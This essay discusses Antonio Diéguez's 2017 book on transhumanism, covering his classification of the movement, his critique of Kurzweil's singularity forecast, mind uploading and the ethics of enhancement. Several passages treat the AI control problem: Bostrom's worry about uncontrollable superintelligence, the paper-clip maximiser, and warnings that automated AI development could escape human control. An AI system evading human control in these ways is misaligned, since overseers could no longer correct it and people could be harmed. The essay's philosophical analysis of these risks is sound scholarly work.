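# Antonio Diéguez's book "Transhumanismo: la búsqueda tecnológica del mejoramiento humano" (2017)

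## What is the book about, and how does it classify transhumanists?

*Transhumanismo: la búsqueda tecnológica del mejoramiento humano* ("Transhumanism: the technological pursuit of human enhancement"), published in 2017 by the Barcelona publisher Herder, is a book by Antonio Diéguez, professor of logic and philosophy of science at the University of Málaga. It is about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to change human beings beyond their present biological limits. Diéguez criticizes the movement but agrees with it on more points than its critics usually do.

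Diéguez's earlier books dealt with the philosophy of biology and with scientific realism, roughly the thesis that successful scientific theories describe the world as it is. Echeverría (2021), who reviewed *Transhumanismo* for a journal of Ortega studies, credits Diéguez's command of the material to a year at Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, then directed by Julian Savulescu, a leading advocate of human enhancement. The centre was one floor above the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Diéguez got much of his information first-hand from Savulescu and from Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg.

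Diéguez opens the introduction with a page of questions about whether the reader would like to live indefinitely and stay young, feed by photosynthesis like a plant, learn the piano in five minutes with a brain implant, or merge with every other intelligent being into one cosmic mind. Transhumanists have promised all of this, he says, and one of the promised technologies, a prosthesis that the brain controls directly, already exists in an early form. He wrote the book because the promises are not equally credible, a good deal of junk circulates with them, and readers have trouble telling credible discourse from what he calls "charlatanería", charlatanry in the New Age style.

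In the first of five chapters, Diéguez explains what transhumanism is, where it came from and what kinds there are. Chapter 2 covers cyborgs, intelligent machines and the singularity, the predicted moment when machines begin to improve themselves in a runaway process. Chapter 3 covers biomedical enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biomedical means to improve a normal human capacity or add a new one. Chapters 2 and 3 make up more than half of the text. In chapter 4, Diéguez takes a standard for judging enhancement from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. In chapter 5, "Enfriando las promesas" (cooling the promises), he discusses goals, immortality and money.

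In the introduction, Diéguez already calls the forecasts about machines poorly founded, treating them as either very remote possibilities or millenarian fantasies. He finds the arguments for biomedical enhancement well constructed and impossible to dismiss, and he prefers sensible regulation to a ban.

### More's definition

In *La singularidad tecnológica y el desafío posthumano*, Diéguez takes his definition of transhumanism from the philosopher Max More, whose 1990 article was one of the movement's first texts. More describes transhumanism as a set of philosophies that seek to guide us towards a posthuman condition. A posthuman descends from humans or is made by them, but differs too much from them to count as human.

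More keeps humanism's respect for reason and science, its commitment to progress, and its valuing of this life over a supernatural one after death. He adds the expectation that neuroscience, drugs, life extension, nanotechnology, artificial "ultraintelligence" and space exploration will radically alter our nature and the lives open to us. He goes beyond the ordinary humanist hope that people will live better, because he expects them to turn into something else and wants philosophy to help them do so.

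Diéguez gives a shorter definition: the attempt to transform human beings substantially through the direct application of technology (quoted from the book in a review by Gutierro Carrasco, 2018). It describes a project, whereas More described a body of thought. The words "substantially" and "direct" limit the definition most, since they exclude glasses, which don't change anyone substantially, and schooling, which doesn't apply technology directly to the pupil.

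Philosophers disagree about whether More can claim humanism as an ancestor. Diéguez (2020), in *La función ideológica del transhumanismo y algunos de sus presupuestos*, thinks the resemblance is misleading. He argues that humanists put the human being at the centre, while for transhumanists the arrival of the posthuman justifies everything, and that people will sooner or later have to choose whether to work for the human or the posthuman. He cites the philosopher Gilbert Hottois for the opposite view, that transhumanism is a humanism. Diéguez's objection is strong against people who want a new species but much weaker against those who want thirty more healthy years, and More's definition includes both.

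### The tree of transhumanisms

Diéguez had begun to sort the movement some years before the book. Diéguez (2013), in *Biología sintética, transhumanismo y ciencia bien ordenada*, separates a cultural transhumanism, which he traces to postmodern critics of humanism such as Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida, from a technoscientific transhumanism, which he traces to scientists and engineers. In chapter 1 of the book, according to Gutierro Carrasco and to another reviewer, Cascales Tornel (2019), he keeps that division and splits the technoscientific side again. With the best-known names attached, the tree looks like this:

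- Transhumanism
  - Cultural transhumanism, or critical posthumanism, a critique of the humanist idea of the human being (Donna Haraway, Rosi Braidotti)
  - Technoscientific transhumanism, a programme for actually remaking human beings
    - by machines and artificial intelligence (Hans Moravec, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom)
    - by biology and medicine (John Harris, Julian Savulescu)

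Diéguez places Haraway on the cultural branch, and in the 2013 article he calls her 1985 "Cyborg Manifesto" perhaps its most representative text. Haraway, an American feminist theorist, used the cyborg, a compound of organism and machine, as a picture of what people already are. In her view, the old oppositions between man and machine, or nature and culture, no longer hold, and feminism that relies on them needs revising too. Her view doesn't call for surgery, and cultural transhumanists, as Diéguez describes them, even reject the medical remaking of human beings. They criticize a concept of "man" that they attribute to Eurocentric, racist, sexist and speciesist prejudice. Cascales Tornel reports that chapter 1 also presents the philosopher Braidotti, alongside Haraway, as holding that we are already transhuman.

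Diéguez himself also places most of the thinkers in the machine branch. The 2013 list includes Minsky (a founder of artificial intelligence), Moravec (a roboticist) and Kurzweil (an inventor). Diéguez cites Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) as typical. In that book, superintelligent robots, our "mental" descendants, take over the planet, and Moravec considers immortality through mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. Bostrom belongs here because Diéguez, in the essay on the singularity, discusses him right after Kurzweil, as the author of a more sober argument that superintelligence is coming. Superintelligence here means an artificial system far more intelligent than any human across most fields.

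It is less clear who belongs to the biological and medical branch. Cascales Tornel mentions the British bioethicist Harris alongside Kurzweil, as someone who insists that we keep improving human capacities. Harris is placed in this branch because of the subject of his book *Enhancing Evolution*. Echeverría counts Savulescu among the famous transhumanists whom Diéguez met at Oxford, though Savulescu might not accept the label. In the 2020 article, Diéguez warns that not all defenders of biomedical enhancement consider themselves transhumanists, so people are placed in this branch for what they argue, whether or not they call themselves transhumanists.

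Some thinkers are hard to place in this scheme. Diéguez himself discusses one, the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who argued in *Rules for the Human Park* (1999) that humanists had tried and failed to tame people by giving them canonical texts to read, and that more direct methods would have to take over. Diéguez takes these to mean eugenics and genetic manipulation. Sloterdijk's complaint therefore fits the cultural side of the scheme, while his remedy fits the technoscientific side. Bostrom is hard to place at the scheme's lower level, because he wrote a book on superintelligence and also edited one on human enhancement with Savulescu.

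The machine and biology branches are easier to understand as routes to the posthuman than as separate camps. In 2013, Diéguez said that technoscientific transhumanists aimed for a cyber-organism that is also genetically redesigned, which requires both routes. By 2020 he was describing a sequence in which biotechnology first improves the body and people then discard it as soon as they can. The two routes also lead to different kinds of posthuman. In the interview *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables* (Catalán, 2025), Diéguez explains that genetic change would yield a new species once the altered people could breed only with their own kind, a test biologists would recognise. Those who want union with the machine would call the hybrid a new species mainly because of its powers, such as its intelligence or lifespan, which is not a biological criterion.

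The division between cultural and technoscientific transhumanism has a worse problem, which is that Haraway is not a transhumanist if transhumanism is the attempt to transform human beings by applying technology to them. In 2013 Diéguez linked the two camps by saying that both see removing the border between human and machine as a liberation. But Haraway wants to remove a distinction from our thinking, while Moravec wants to leave the body behind. Haraway and Diéguez also use "cyborg" differently. She says we are already cyborgs, whereas he told Catalán that neither a pacemaker nor a cochlear implant makes anyone a cyborg.

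By 2020 Diéguez had revised this classification in a footnote, which treats technoscientific posthumanism as merely the extreme form of transhumanism and sets aside "cultural posthumanism", represented by Braidotti. This leaves a scale that runs from modest enhancement to the replacement of the species. He already leaned toward this view in the book's introduction, where he says he will keep the partisans of a new species in the background and concentrate on changes that leave people recognisably human. He refers readers to one radical manifesto, Simon Young's *Designer Evolution*, so that they can judge for themselves, but advises them not to buy it. The scale is more useful than the division into branches because his verdicts depend far more on how much someone wants to change than on which branch they belong to.

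### Why the movement persuades

In the introduction, Diéguez gives two reasons why transhumanism is attractive even though many people distrust it. It resembles traditional religions, and it has a popular connection with science and new technology.

Transhumanism resembles religion mainly in its eschatology, the doctrine of last things. Gutierro Carrasco reports the phrase "project of lay salvation" from chapter 1, and notes that immortality becomes a matter of repairing the biological errors of ageing and death, rather than a prize. Some transhumanists are open about the parallel. Cascales Tornel quotes from the book a creed by Martine Rothblatt, founder of the company United Therapeutics, in which death is optional and God is technological. Diéguez (2014), in *La acción tecnológica desde la perspectiva orteguiana*, had already compared the radical forms of transhumanism to a secular religion.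 He found it peculiar that this religion would save the species that comes after us rather than its own faithful, and he could not picture the last Neanderthals celebrating the arrival of their superiors.

The joke works against anyone who welcomes a successor species, but not against Kurzweil, who promises his readers that they themselves will live as long as they like. A resemblance to religion doesn't refute transhumanism either, since people prayed for deliverance from smallpox long before a vaccine made it possible.

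Unlike most prophets, transhumanists can point to real results. Diéguez lists some for Catalán: rejuvenation experiments in mice, the editing of genes in human embryos for research, and brain–machine interfaces that help severely paralysed patients communicate. He adds that mind uploading is science fiction and will remain so. Even so, the real results can make the speculative claims seem more credible. Someone who has just read about a paralysed patient using a computer will find uploading a little less absurd, although the interface is hardly any evidence for it.

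Diéguez also discusses how competition for money affects research, in chapter 5 under the heading "El «negocio de las promesas»" (the business of promises). Gutierro Carrasco gives the fullest account of the argument. Research depends on state grants and large private investments, and there is never enough for everyone, so scientists compete by promising great things. The more a promise sounds like science fiction, the more widely it spreads. Scientists don't have to lie for this to happen, because the cautious lose ground to the bold. When the promises later fail, the public grows wary. Diéguez therefore wants researchers in fields such as synthetic biology, which aims to design and build living systems as engineers build machines, to state what they have achieved and what they can realistically expect soon.

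Cascales Tornel adds, from the same chapter, that the pressure for results steers research towards whatever attracts investors, which may not be good for the rest of us. Diéguez still held this view in 2025, when he told Catalán that the promises of Silicon Valley executives owe a good deal to the need to keep venture capitalists investing. This explanation fits laboratories and companies best. It accounts for much of what a rejuvenation start-up says but little of what Harris says, because he offers an ethical argument that anyone can check without knowing who paid for it.

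In the 2020 article, Diéguez extends his criticism from money to politics. He argues that transhumanist talk has an ideological function, whatever transhumanists intend. It helps to justify some technological policies over others, and it soothes people while distracting them from urgent problems with the technology they already have. He borrows from the French thinker Bruno Latour the idea that the ruling classes gave up on leading in the 1980s and have since been looking for a way to escape the world everyone else lives in. Diéguez adds that transhumanists cover for them by assuring a wide public that everyone can escape, either to Mars or into a machine. They also reassure people who feel that technology is slipping out of control that we will soon direct our own evolution.

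Diéguez thinks much of transhumanism's persuasive force comes from assumptions that are seldom properly discussed. He lists thirteen, including the ideas that life and mind are fundamentally information, that genes fix our traits more rigidly than current science allows, and that whatever technology makes feasible will happen regardless of what anyone wants. He does not say that every transhumanist holds all thirteen, or that all of them are false.

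This is an interpretation, and Diéguez doesn't measure any effect on what voters or governments do. It is also easy to take too far. He complains that extreme positions crowd out moderate ones like his own, and gives Catalán the example of Bostrom, who in one book expects superintelligence will probably end our species and in a later one, *Deep Utopia*, describes it solving all our problems. This is harsh on Bostrom, because by Diéguez's own summary the paradise depends on our getting the machines to share human ethics, and Bostrom can describe that outcome while still fearing we won't achieve it.

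Even if he is right about the motives, the promises could still be true. A company in need of investors might announce that it is close to a cure for ageing whether or not it is, so the announcement is not evidence either way. Suppose the claim has a one-in-ten chance of being true, and the company would make it nine times out of ten whether or not it were true. After the announcement, the chance is still one in ten. The motive doesn't make the claim less likely to be true, and anyone who wants a better estimate has to look at experimental evidence, such as results in mice.

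In the 2020 article, Diéguez gives an example of transhumanist talk in the service of business. He writes that drug regulators are under growing pressure to accept old age as a disease, and that doing so would make trials of anti-ageing treatments much easier and open a gigantic market. Yet he also thinks there are good philosophical reasons for the classification, so the people with money at stake may be right. He is unconvinced by the usual objection that ageing is natural and universal, because every disease is natural and influenza is universal too.

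## Does the book expect superintelligence and a singularity?

Diéguez doesn't expect superintelligence or a singularity in the foreseeable future, though he admits he can't show that they are impossible. He says in the introduction that he has a low opinion of the forecasts even if one grants a general artificial intelligence, meaning a machine that can handle any kind of problem as people do. Reviewers outline the chapter, and Diéguez makes many of the same arguments in his own words in his 2016 article on the singularity. The definition of the singularity that Gutierro Carrasco reports from the book is almost word for word the one in the article.

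### Moravec's robots

Moravec held that machines more intelligent than us would threaten our existence, and that we could survive only by becoming such machines ourselves. He later softened this view and, according to Gutierro Carrasco, came to think that people would probably fill their time with social, recreational and artistic activities, rather like pensioners.

When two species depend on the same limited resource, the better competitor can drive the other to extinction, which ecologists call competitive exclusion. Diéguez replies that even very superior robots need not do this to us. They might only shrink our niche, the part of the environment we live off, or they might live in a world so foreign to ours that they never notice us.

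This is a good reply to anyone who thinks our extinction is inevitable, but it isn't very reassuring. Robots would need energy, metals and land, as we do. We could survive and still be badly off, like mountain gorillas, whose niche people have shrunk without wiping them out. Being ignored isn't safe either. Diéguez himself writes in the 2016 article that a superintelligence would destroy us through indifference, not malice.

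Diéguez has a better objection to the way Moravec and his allies treat the future as settled. Labrador Montero's (2018) review in *Arbor* reports that he sees technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course whatever people decide, behind the ideas of Moravec, Minsky and Kurzweil. Diéguez accepts that we can't give up technology, but he thinks we can disobey the "technological imperative", the rule that whatever is technically possible must be done. He wants values to guide technology policy. If he is right, whether superintelligent robots ever arrive depends partly on what people choose to build.

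### Kurzweil's argument

The idea of a runaway improvement in machines is older than Kurzweil. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention we need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Diéguez calls that proviso a pious wish. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used the word "singularity" in 1993 for such an explosion, which he thought would end the human era. Kurzweil gave it dates and a happy ending. His argument, as Diéguez sets it out, goes like this:

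1. Moore's law, which the engineer Gordon Moore formulated in 1965, holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years.
2. Kurzweil generalises this into a Law of Accelerating Returns, on which information technology as a whole grows exponentially. When one kind of hardware reaches its limit, a new "paradigm" takes over and the growth carries on.
3. By 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Kurzweil counts this as intelligence equal to a human's.
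4. Machines will then improve themselves, or build better machines that do the same. By about 2045 they will control everything, including the materials and energy they need to keep growing, and will begin to spread through the cosmos.

In Kurzweil's view, humans will avoid being left behind by merging with the machines. He even says that future machines will be human because their intelligence will have a human origin, a conclusion Diéguez finds debatable.

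Exponential growth explains some of Kurzweil's confidence. Diéguez published the article in 2016, 29 years before 2045. If computing power doubles every two years, it will double 14.5 times in that period and grow about 23,000-fold. If it doubles every eighteen months, it will double 19.3 times and grow about 660,000-fold. A six-month difference in the doubling time changes the result almost thirtyfold, which is a reason not to read precise dates off the curve.

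Diéguez objects that Moore's law isn't really a law, but a pattern that has held so far without any physical cause that requires it to continue. He also repeats a joke against his own side, that the number of researchers predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. Moore himself offered the law as a target for the microelectronics industry, and has said he thinks the singularity will never happen.

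He adds that all known exponential growth eventually levels off. Kurzweil accepts this for Moore's law but not for his own, broader law. In 2016 Diéguez pointed to signs that the levelling off had begun. *Nature* had just reported that the semiconductor industry was about to acknowledge that Moore's law was nearing its end, and an Intel executive had said the company would put energy efficiency ahead of speed. Processor speeds had been stuck since 2004 because faster chips overheated. Believers in the singularity hoped that quantum computers would restart the growth. Diéguez replied that researchers had got only twelve quantum bits to work together, for a fraction of a microsecond, so no one could know how fast that technology would progress.

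But Diéguez recognizes that a plateau would refute Kurzweil only if it came early enough. Suppose that superintelligence needs 1,000 times the computing power of 2016. Doubling every two years would reach that level in 2036, so a plateau in 2040 would come too late to matter. If growth stopped in 2030, computing power would have grown only 128-fold and Kurzweil would be wrong. If superintelligence needs 100,000 times the power, even uninterrupted doubling every two years would miss the 2045 date.

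Nobody knows what the real requirement is, or whether there is one, so Diéguez can't show much by pointing out that exponential growth ends. But the burden of proof is on Kurzweil, who claims to know the date. Kurzweil asserts that the great transformations will come before growth reaches its limit, and Diéguez complains that his only support for this is confidence in his own law.

### Is computing power enough?

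Even if the growth does continue, Diéguez doubts that it would produce intelligence. In 2016 he granted that AI had some remarkable achievements, such as IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and AlphaGo, which beat human champions at Go. But each worked only in its own domain. He wrote that an expert system, like a pocket calculator, is far more intelligent than a person at one task but perfectly useless outside it.

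He also thought deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, involved no great theoretical leap, and he credited its success to Bayes's theorem, faster computers and huge amounts of data. He was wrong to credit Bayes's theorem, since engineers mostly train these networks by adjusting them little by little to reduce their errors. He was right that the basic ideas were old. But this supports Kurzweil's argument at least as much as it weakens it, because if old methods become much better with more computing power, then growth in computing power matters a great deal.

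Diéguez also raises a doubt about computability. A problem is computable if an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure, can always find the right answer. He says there are good reasons to think that not all the problems an intelligent being faces are computable, so a machine that runs only on algorithms might be unable to solve some of them. But this would separate machines from people only if people could solve such problems reliably. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human thought goes beyond computation, but Diéguez sets aside his objection, along with those of the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. Without an argument of that sort, machines and people may share the same limits, and a machine can make a decent guess, as a person does, when it can't solve a problem exactly.

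Diéguez also notes that in 2006 *AI Magazine* asked 25 prominent researchers about the next 25 years of their field, and none mentioned superintelligence or a singularity. This is some evidence that Kurzweil was outside the mainstream, but weaker evidence about what will happen. Diéguez himself adds that many researchers seem to expect a machine with intelligence comparable to ours before the end of the century.

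### Bostrom and the problem of control

Diéguez thinks much better of Bostrom, whom he credits with intellectual honesty. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doesn't talk about a singularity, and he admits that the project has turned out far harder than once thought. He treats superintelligence as a threat to our existence and doesn't soften this by promising that we will upload our minds or fuse with the machines.

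Bostrom looks for ways to stop a superintelligence from being hostile to human interests, but Diéguez finished Bostrom's book with the bleak impression that none of them would really work. He argues that we would be practically defenseless against such a system, so every method of control would fail unless the system had somehow come to accept that it should respect and promote our interests. He thinks this is a lot to hope for, because a superintelligence would have a different history from ours and a different body, if it had one. It wouldn't have grown up among people and might have no emotions, so he sees little reason to expect it to develop an ethics like ours.

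A superintelligence might be dangerous without hating us. Diéguez uses the stock example of a machine built to make as many paper clips as possible, whatever the consequences. It would harm us only because we were in its way.

The argument from difference is serious, but "futile" is too strong. Diéguez assumes that a machine would have to develop an ethics from its own alien experience. But engineers can train a system on human writing and reward it for acting as people want, which gives it some connection to our history. Nobody has shown that this would still hold in a system much cleverer than its makers.

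Diéguez interviewed Bostrom's colleague Sandberg in *Una mirada al futuro de la tecnología y del ser humano* (2015). Sandberg told him that many transhumanists shared the worry that powerful AI would arrive before good methods of controlling it. He thought safety work had to come first, since we might not get a second chance.

According to Diéguez, though, Bostrom and Kurzweil both believe that superintelligence will come fairly soon and suddenly, and that it will dominate us unless we take radical measures. He thinks both rely more on their visions of the future than on data.

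### Should we abandon general AI?

Diéguez makes his own proposal in the 2016 article. If superintelligence is possible, he writes, we should limit AI to systems that carry out specific tasks and permanently give up trying to build a general one. Gutierro Carrasco reports that the book makes the same proposal and also calls for a mature "technoethics" to bring AI research under control.

Diéguez's advice to forbid such a machine seems odd at first, because he doubts that anyone can build one. In the same article he quotes with approval the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who considers true AI logically possible but utterly implausible, since we have no idea how to begin.

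The two positions are consistent, though. If general AI can't be built, abandoning it means giving up little more than research that would have failed. If it can be built and we couldn't control it, abandoning it might save us. Even a small chance of such a large disaster justifies caution. Diéguez seems to have recognized this point, because he opens a later chapter on AI, *Gobernanza y control institucional para el futuro de la inteligencia artificial*, with a remark by the philosopher David Chalmers that even a small probability of a singularity is worth thinking about in advance.

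But he can't then dismiss other people for reasoning in the same way. In *El apocalipsis*, Diéguez (2026) mocks the calculations of longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future. He singles out Toby Ord, who puts the risk from uncontrolled superintelligence this century at one in ten. Diéguez complains that longtermists would want us to take the risk very seriously even if it were much smaller, because the effects would be so large. He could reasonably say that Ord's number is made up, but his own case for abandoning general AI depends on the same inference.

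The proposal also has practical problems. Every country capable of the research would have to agree to it, and someone would have to decide where specific tasks end and general intelligence begins. The second problem has turned out to be worse than it looked in 2016, because companies built today's broadly capable language models largely by training them on what sounds like a very specific task, predicting the next piece of a text.

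### Mind uploading and the radical cyborg

Kurzweil and Moravec offer uploading as the way to survive. In Moravec's version, engineers transfer a person's mind to a machine that simulates how the person's neurons behave. The person then lives as long as the machine lasts, or as long as someone keeps copying the mind.

This plan relies on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. Pain, for instance, is the state that damage causes and that leads to wincing and avoidance. If functionalism is right, silicon could in principle have that state, just as brain tissue can. Labrador Montero says that Diéguez examines functionalism in depth in chapter 2. Diéguez writes in the introduction that the dream of uploading also contains a much older dualism, the belief that a mind can leave its body.

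The charge of dualism is fair against people who describe the mind as a separate thing that could leave one body and enter another body or a machine, but not against functionalists in general. Functionalists can hold that a mind could move from a brain to a computer without being a separate substance, just as a melody can move from a piano to a violin.

The harder problem is personal identity, or whether an uploaded mind would be the same person as the original. Another reviewer, Serra Olivero (2019), reports that Diéguez raises it in the last part of the chapter, under the heading "Una charla con mis copias inmortales" (a chat with my immortal copies). If the copying is perfect and leaves the original person unharmed, there are now two beings with the same memories, and the one made of flesh will still grow old and die. The copy's immortality would be little comfort to that person. Destroying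 the original during the copying would leave only one being with those memories, but it is hard to see how killing someone could make them survive as the copy.

A functionalist can answer that survival is just the continuation of the right pattern, and that we feel otherwise only because we have never had copies. Sandberg gave Diéguez a different answer when they discussed radical enhancement. He thought that continuity matters to some extent, but that personal identity may be overrated as a guide, and that it may matter more that the future contains beings with excellent lives than that any of them are us. That view is respectable, but it doesn't help someone who wants to upload because they are afraid of dying.

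Diéguez is more open to adding machines to the body piece by piece. He told Catalán that brain-controlled prostheses will become more common, and he cited the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who expects that within a few years people will control phones and computers by thought, using electrodes on the skull. He also noted that many countries are promoting laws on "neurorights" to keep our minds private and free from outside manipulation.

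He draws the line at what Gutierro Carrasco calls the radical cyborg, a brain controlling a wholly mechanical body in real time. Diéguez thinks the result would be far from admirable or desirable, and that it might destroy the human personality. This is a psychological prediction that no one has been able to test. Many people have lost the use of most of their bodies and kept their personalities, which is at least some evidence against it, although they didn't also acquire mechanical bodies.

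Diéguez is also unclear about who counts as a cyborg. One part of chapter 2 is titled "La era del cíborg ha comenzado" (the age of the cyborg has begun), yet he told Catalán that people with pacemakers or cochlear implants are not cyborgs. In the same reply, he defined a cyborg as an organism in which the artificial is closely connected with the organic. A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve directly, so a person with one ought to count by that definition.

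### From a ban to regulation

Diéguez was still sceptical in *Cuerpos inadecuados* (2021), his second book on transhumanism. Echeverría quotes him as saying that he doesn't expect a superintelligence that wants to dominate the world to appear in the foreseeable future. We have only narrow AI, he writes, and no machine that is even remotely self-aware, since we don't know what consciousness is, let alone how to create it. He had turned his attention to governance, which he thinks will decide our future, and he wanted digital ethics to carry as much weight in public debate as bioethics.

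The phrase "wants to dominate the world" makes the danger too easy to dismiss. The paper-clip machine doesn't want to dominate anything and doesn't need to be conscious. Diéguez himself had made the point about indifference five years earlier.

By 2025 he was defending regulation rather than a ban. He told Catalán that the aim is not to do away with these technologies, and that AI is already very beneficial, for example in health care. He called the European Union's rules on AI a model and thought much of the criticism of them was unfair. He answered the complaint that regulation holds back progress by saying that strict rules have helped aviation, and asked why AI should be an exception. He said that without regulation, executives such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk would decide the future of humanity.

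This position differs from the one in the 2017 book and is more workable. The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that supply general-purpose AI but doesn't forbid it. Someone who wanted to abandon general AI for good would find the Act far too lenient.

His opinion of Bostrom had changed as well. In 2016 he praised Bostrom for warning us honestly. By 2025 he was using Bostrom as his example of extreme talk in both directions. In the 2026 essay he calls the analysis in *Superintelligence* "supposedly" definitive.

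In that essay Diéguez suspects that apocalyptic talk in Silicon Valley is partly a marketing strategy, a version of his argument about the business of promises. He thinks it also has a political use. Executives say that an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy us, a friendly one would save us, and only they know how to build the friendly one, so governments must leave them alone. Diéguez concludes that containing Silicon Valley is easier and more urgent than containing AI. But regulating the executives is the right response whether the danger is real or they are exaggerating it to avoid regulation.

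### The forecasts in late 2026

The claim that AI works only in narrow domains is now out of date. A single general-purpose model can write software, prove new mathematical theorems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Individual processors no longer speed up as they once did, but computing power has kept growing because manufacturers design chips for AI and companies install them in enormous numbers. Floridi's remark that we have no idea how to begin is much less convincing now, and so is the hope that a slowdown in chips would stop AI early. Diéguez himself has turned to other worries. In *¿Transformará la IA en el futuro la mente humana?* (2026), an essay for the magazine *Jot Down*, he discusses a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which AI agents give such good advice on particular problems that people stop building up the general knowledge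 they share.

Diéguez's other objections still hold. Moore's law is not a law of nature, Kurzweil's date of 2045 is a guess, and progress in AI has done nothing to solve the identity problem with uploading. In the essay on the apocalypse, Diéguez still asks whether general AI, a machine that understands the world at least as well as a human being, is feasible. That question is open, but a machine could be dangerous without understanding the world as we do. His fear that we couldn't control a superintelligence has become more pressing. Fernández (2026), in *¿Hay riesgo de que la superinteligencia escape al control humano?*, reports a warning from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, that automating AI development could speed up an intelligence explosion that would be hard to control. This is Good's 1965 argument, and it doesn't depend on Moore's law, so most of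 Diéguez's objections to Kurzweil don't apply to it.

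## Which human enhancements does the book accept, and by what standard?

Diéguez accepts safe enhancements that leave people recognisably human and help them live the lives they choose. In the book's introduction, he takes his definition of biomedical enhancement from the American philosopher Allen Buchanan, who counts only deliberate interventions that act directly on the body or brain. The definition covers a pill that sharpens attention and a gene that would let people see ultraviolet light. It doesn't settle whether either would be good for anyone, since a new capacity can leave a person worse off.

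The fullest openly available version of chapter 3's argument is in *La biología sintética y el imperativo de mejoramiento* (Diéguez 2016), an article that shares three section headings with the chapter. Diéguez notes there that people in this debate usually define "enhancement" differently, as a change that raises a person's well-being or quality of life. This makes enhancement good by definition, so a duty to enhance looks almost obvious. But he points out that people disagree about what well-being is. They would disagree, for example, about whether a drug that only made users feel better was an enhancement.

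### The duty to enhance

Savulescu defends a principle of procreative beneficence, which tells parents to choose the best qualities they can for their children. As Diéguez reports it, the case that Savulescu, Harris and others make goes like this:

1. Genetic and other enhancements will make people's lives more satisfying and fruitful.
2. Once these enhancements exist, parents who refuse them will leave their children at a disadvantage compared with other children, which is a real harm.
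3. It is therefore irresponsible to leave a child's important traits to genetic chance.
4. Anyone who wants to limit parents' freedom to enhance their children has to justify the limit.

Defenders add that people already improve their children through education and sport, and that it makes no moral difference if a gene produces the same result. They also deny that there is a clear line between treatment and enhancement. Vaccines, for instance, are ordinary medicine, but they give healthy people a resistance they didn't have.

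The second step works better for some traits than for others. If every parent makes their child five centimetres taller, no child gains an advantage in height, but resistance to a disease helps a child whatever other parents do. So the argument supports a duty to protect children's health much better than a duty to make them taller.

Diéguez discusses two deaf women who wanted a deaf child because they saw deafness as a cultural identity worth preserving. They chose a sperm donor whose genes made deafness likely, and had two deaf children. Their choice is defensible on grounds of parental autonomy but seems wrong under the principle of procreative beneficence. Savulescu concluded that autonomy should take precedence unless such choices became common, which he thought unlikely.

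Savulescu isn't contradicting himself, because people have many moral duties that no law enforces. But parents can't apply his principle unless they already know which lives are best, and that is what this couple disputed.

Diéguez doubts that genetic enhancement will be safe enough to be a duty. He cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who described a gene that might add ten points to a person's IQ but also carries a 10% risk of torsion dystonia, a disease that can cause uncontrollable muscle spasms and put people in a wheelchair. Few parents would feel obliged to take that risk with their children.

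Diéguez compares the claim that people have always enhanced themselves to stressing the continuity between a hunter-gatherer's campfire and a nuclear power station. He finds it odd that those who make this claim also present the coming technologies as revolutionary.

### Cognitive enhancement

Some drugs may already improve thinking. Diéguez mentions Ritalin for attention and modafinil for short-term memory and planning, though he says how well such drugs work is still debated.

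Diéguez is more doubtful about genetic enhancement. Because genes act in networks and respond to the environment, he calls talk of a single gene for mathematical intelligence close to fiction. In the article on transhumanism's ideological function, he adds that thousands of genes may affect intelligence and that genetic cognitive enhancement is very implausible on present knowledge.

He sounded less certain in an article he submitted while that one was still under review. In *Edición genética en humanos y la necesaria pregunta por los fines*, Diéguez (2019) suggests that statistical models could identify which genes to change to raise a trait such as intelligence significantly, even if nobody could control the trait completely. He also expects that similar models could help decide which embryos are born and which stay frozen. Choosing between embryos avoids the difficulty of editing thousands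 of genes because it requires no editing.

Diéguez asks whether a society made superintelligent by cognitive enhancement would have enough skilled jobs, how it would protect itself from superintelligent criminals, and whether talented people would get the recognition they wanted when so many others were just as talented. These objections aren't decisive, since the police would be more intelligent too, but he is right that advocates tend to assume, and seldom argue, that better individuals will make a better society.

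### Moral enhancement

Diéguez says much less about moral enhancement, although the title of chapter 3 refers to people who are forever young, good and brilliant. In the article on synthetic biology, he lists but doesn't answer an argument from Savulescu and the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson that science has given us so much power that we'll need better morals to use it well. In 2020 he wrote that improving moral conduct is not impossible but has many technical and social problems, without saying what they were.

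Diéguez told Catalán in 2025 that the happy society transhumanists imagine would require all its members to have voluntarily accepted moral and intellectual enhancement. He didn't think this was realistic even in the distant future. His doubt also applies to Persson and Savulescu's proposal, because the people most likely to misuse a powerful technology are probably among the least likely to volunteer.

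### Why human nature doesn't settle the question

Diéguez rejects the argument, made by many critics, that enhancement would violate human nature. He cites the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who bases human dignity on that nature, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thinks our understanding of ourselves as moral beings depends on it. Diéguez acknowledges a dispute about whether Habermas is an essentialist.

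Diéguez complains that these critics assume a stable human nature exists and determines what we may do, which transhumanists deny. But an argument can fail to persuade opponents and still be correct, so he also needs a reason to think the assumption is false.

In *Reflexiones sobre las tecnologías de mejoramiento genético*, Diéguez (2014) draws on evolutionary biology to explain that no set of properties belongs to all human beings and only to them, because species have blurred boundaries and keep changing. Even "the human genome" is an abstraction that no individual has. And if we did share a fixed nature, it wouldn't follow that we ought to keep it, because it might include traits we would be better off without.

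According to Gutierro Carrasco, the book also argues that human nature, if it exists, must be the source of our weaknesses and miseries as well as our virtues, and must include our habit of transforming ourselves through technology. An appeal to human nature therefore can't forbid self-transformation in general, though it might still forbid particular changes.

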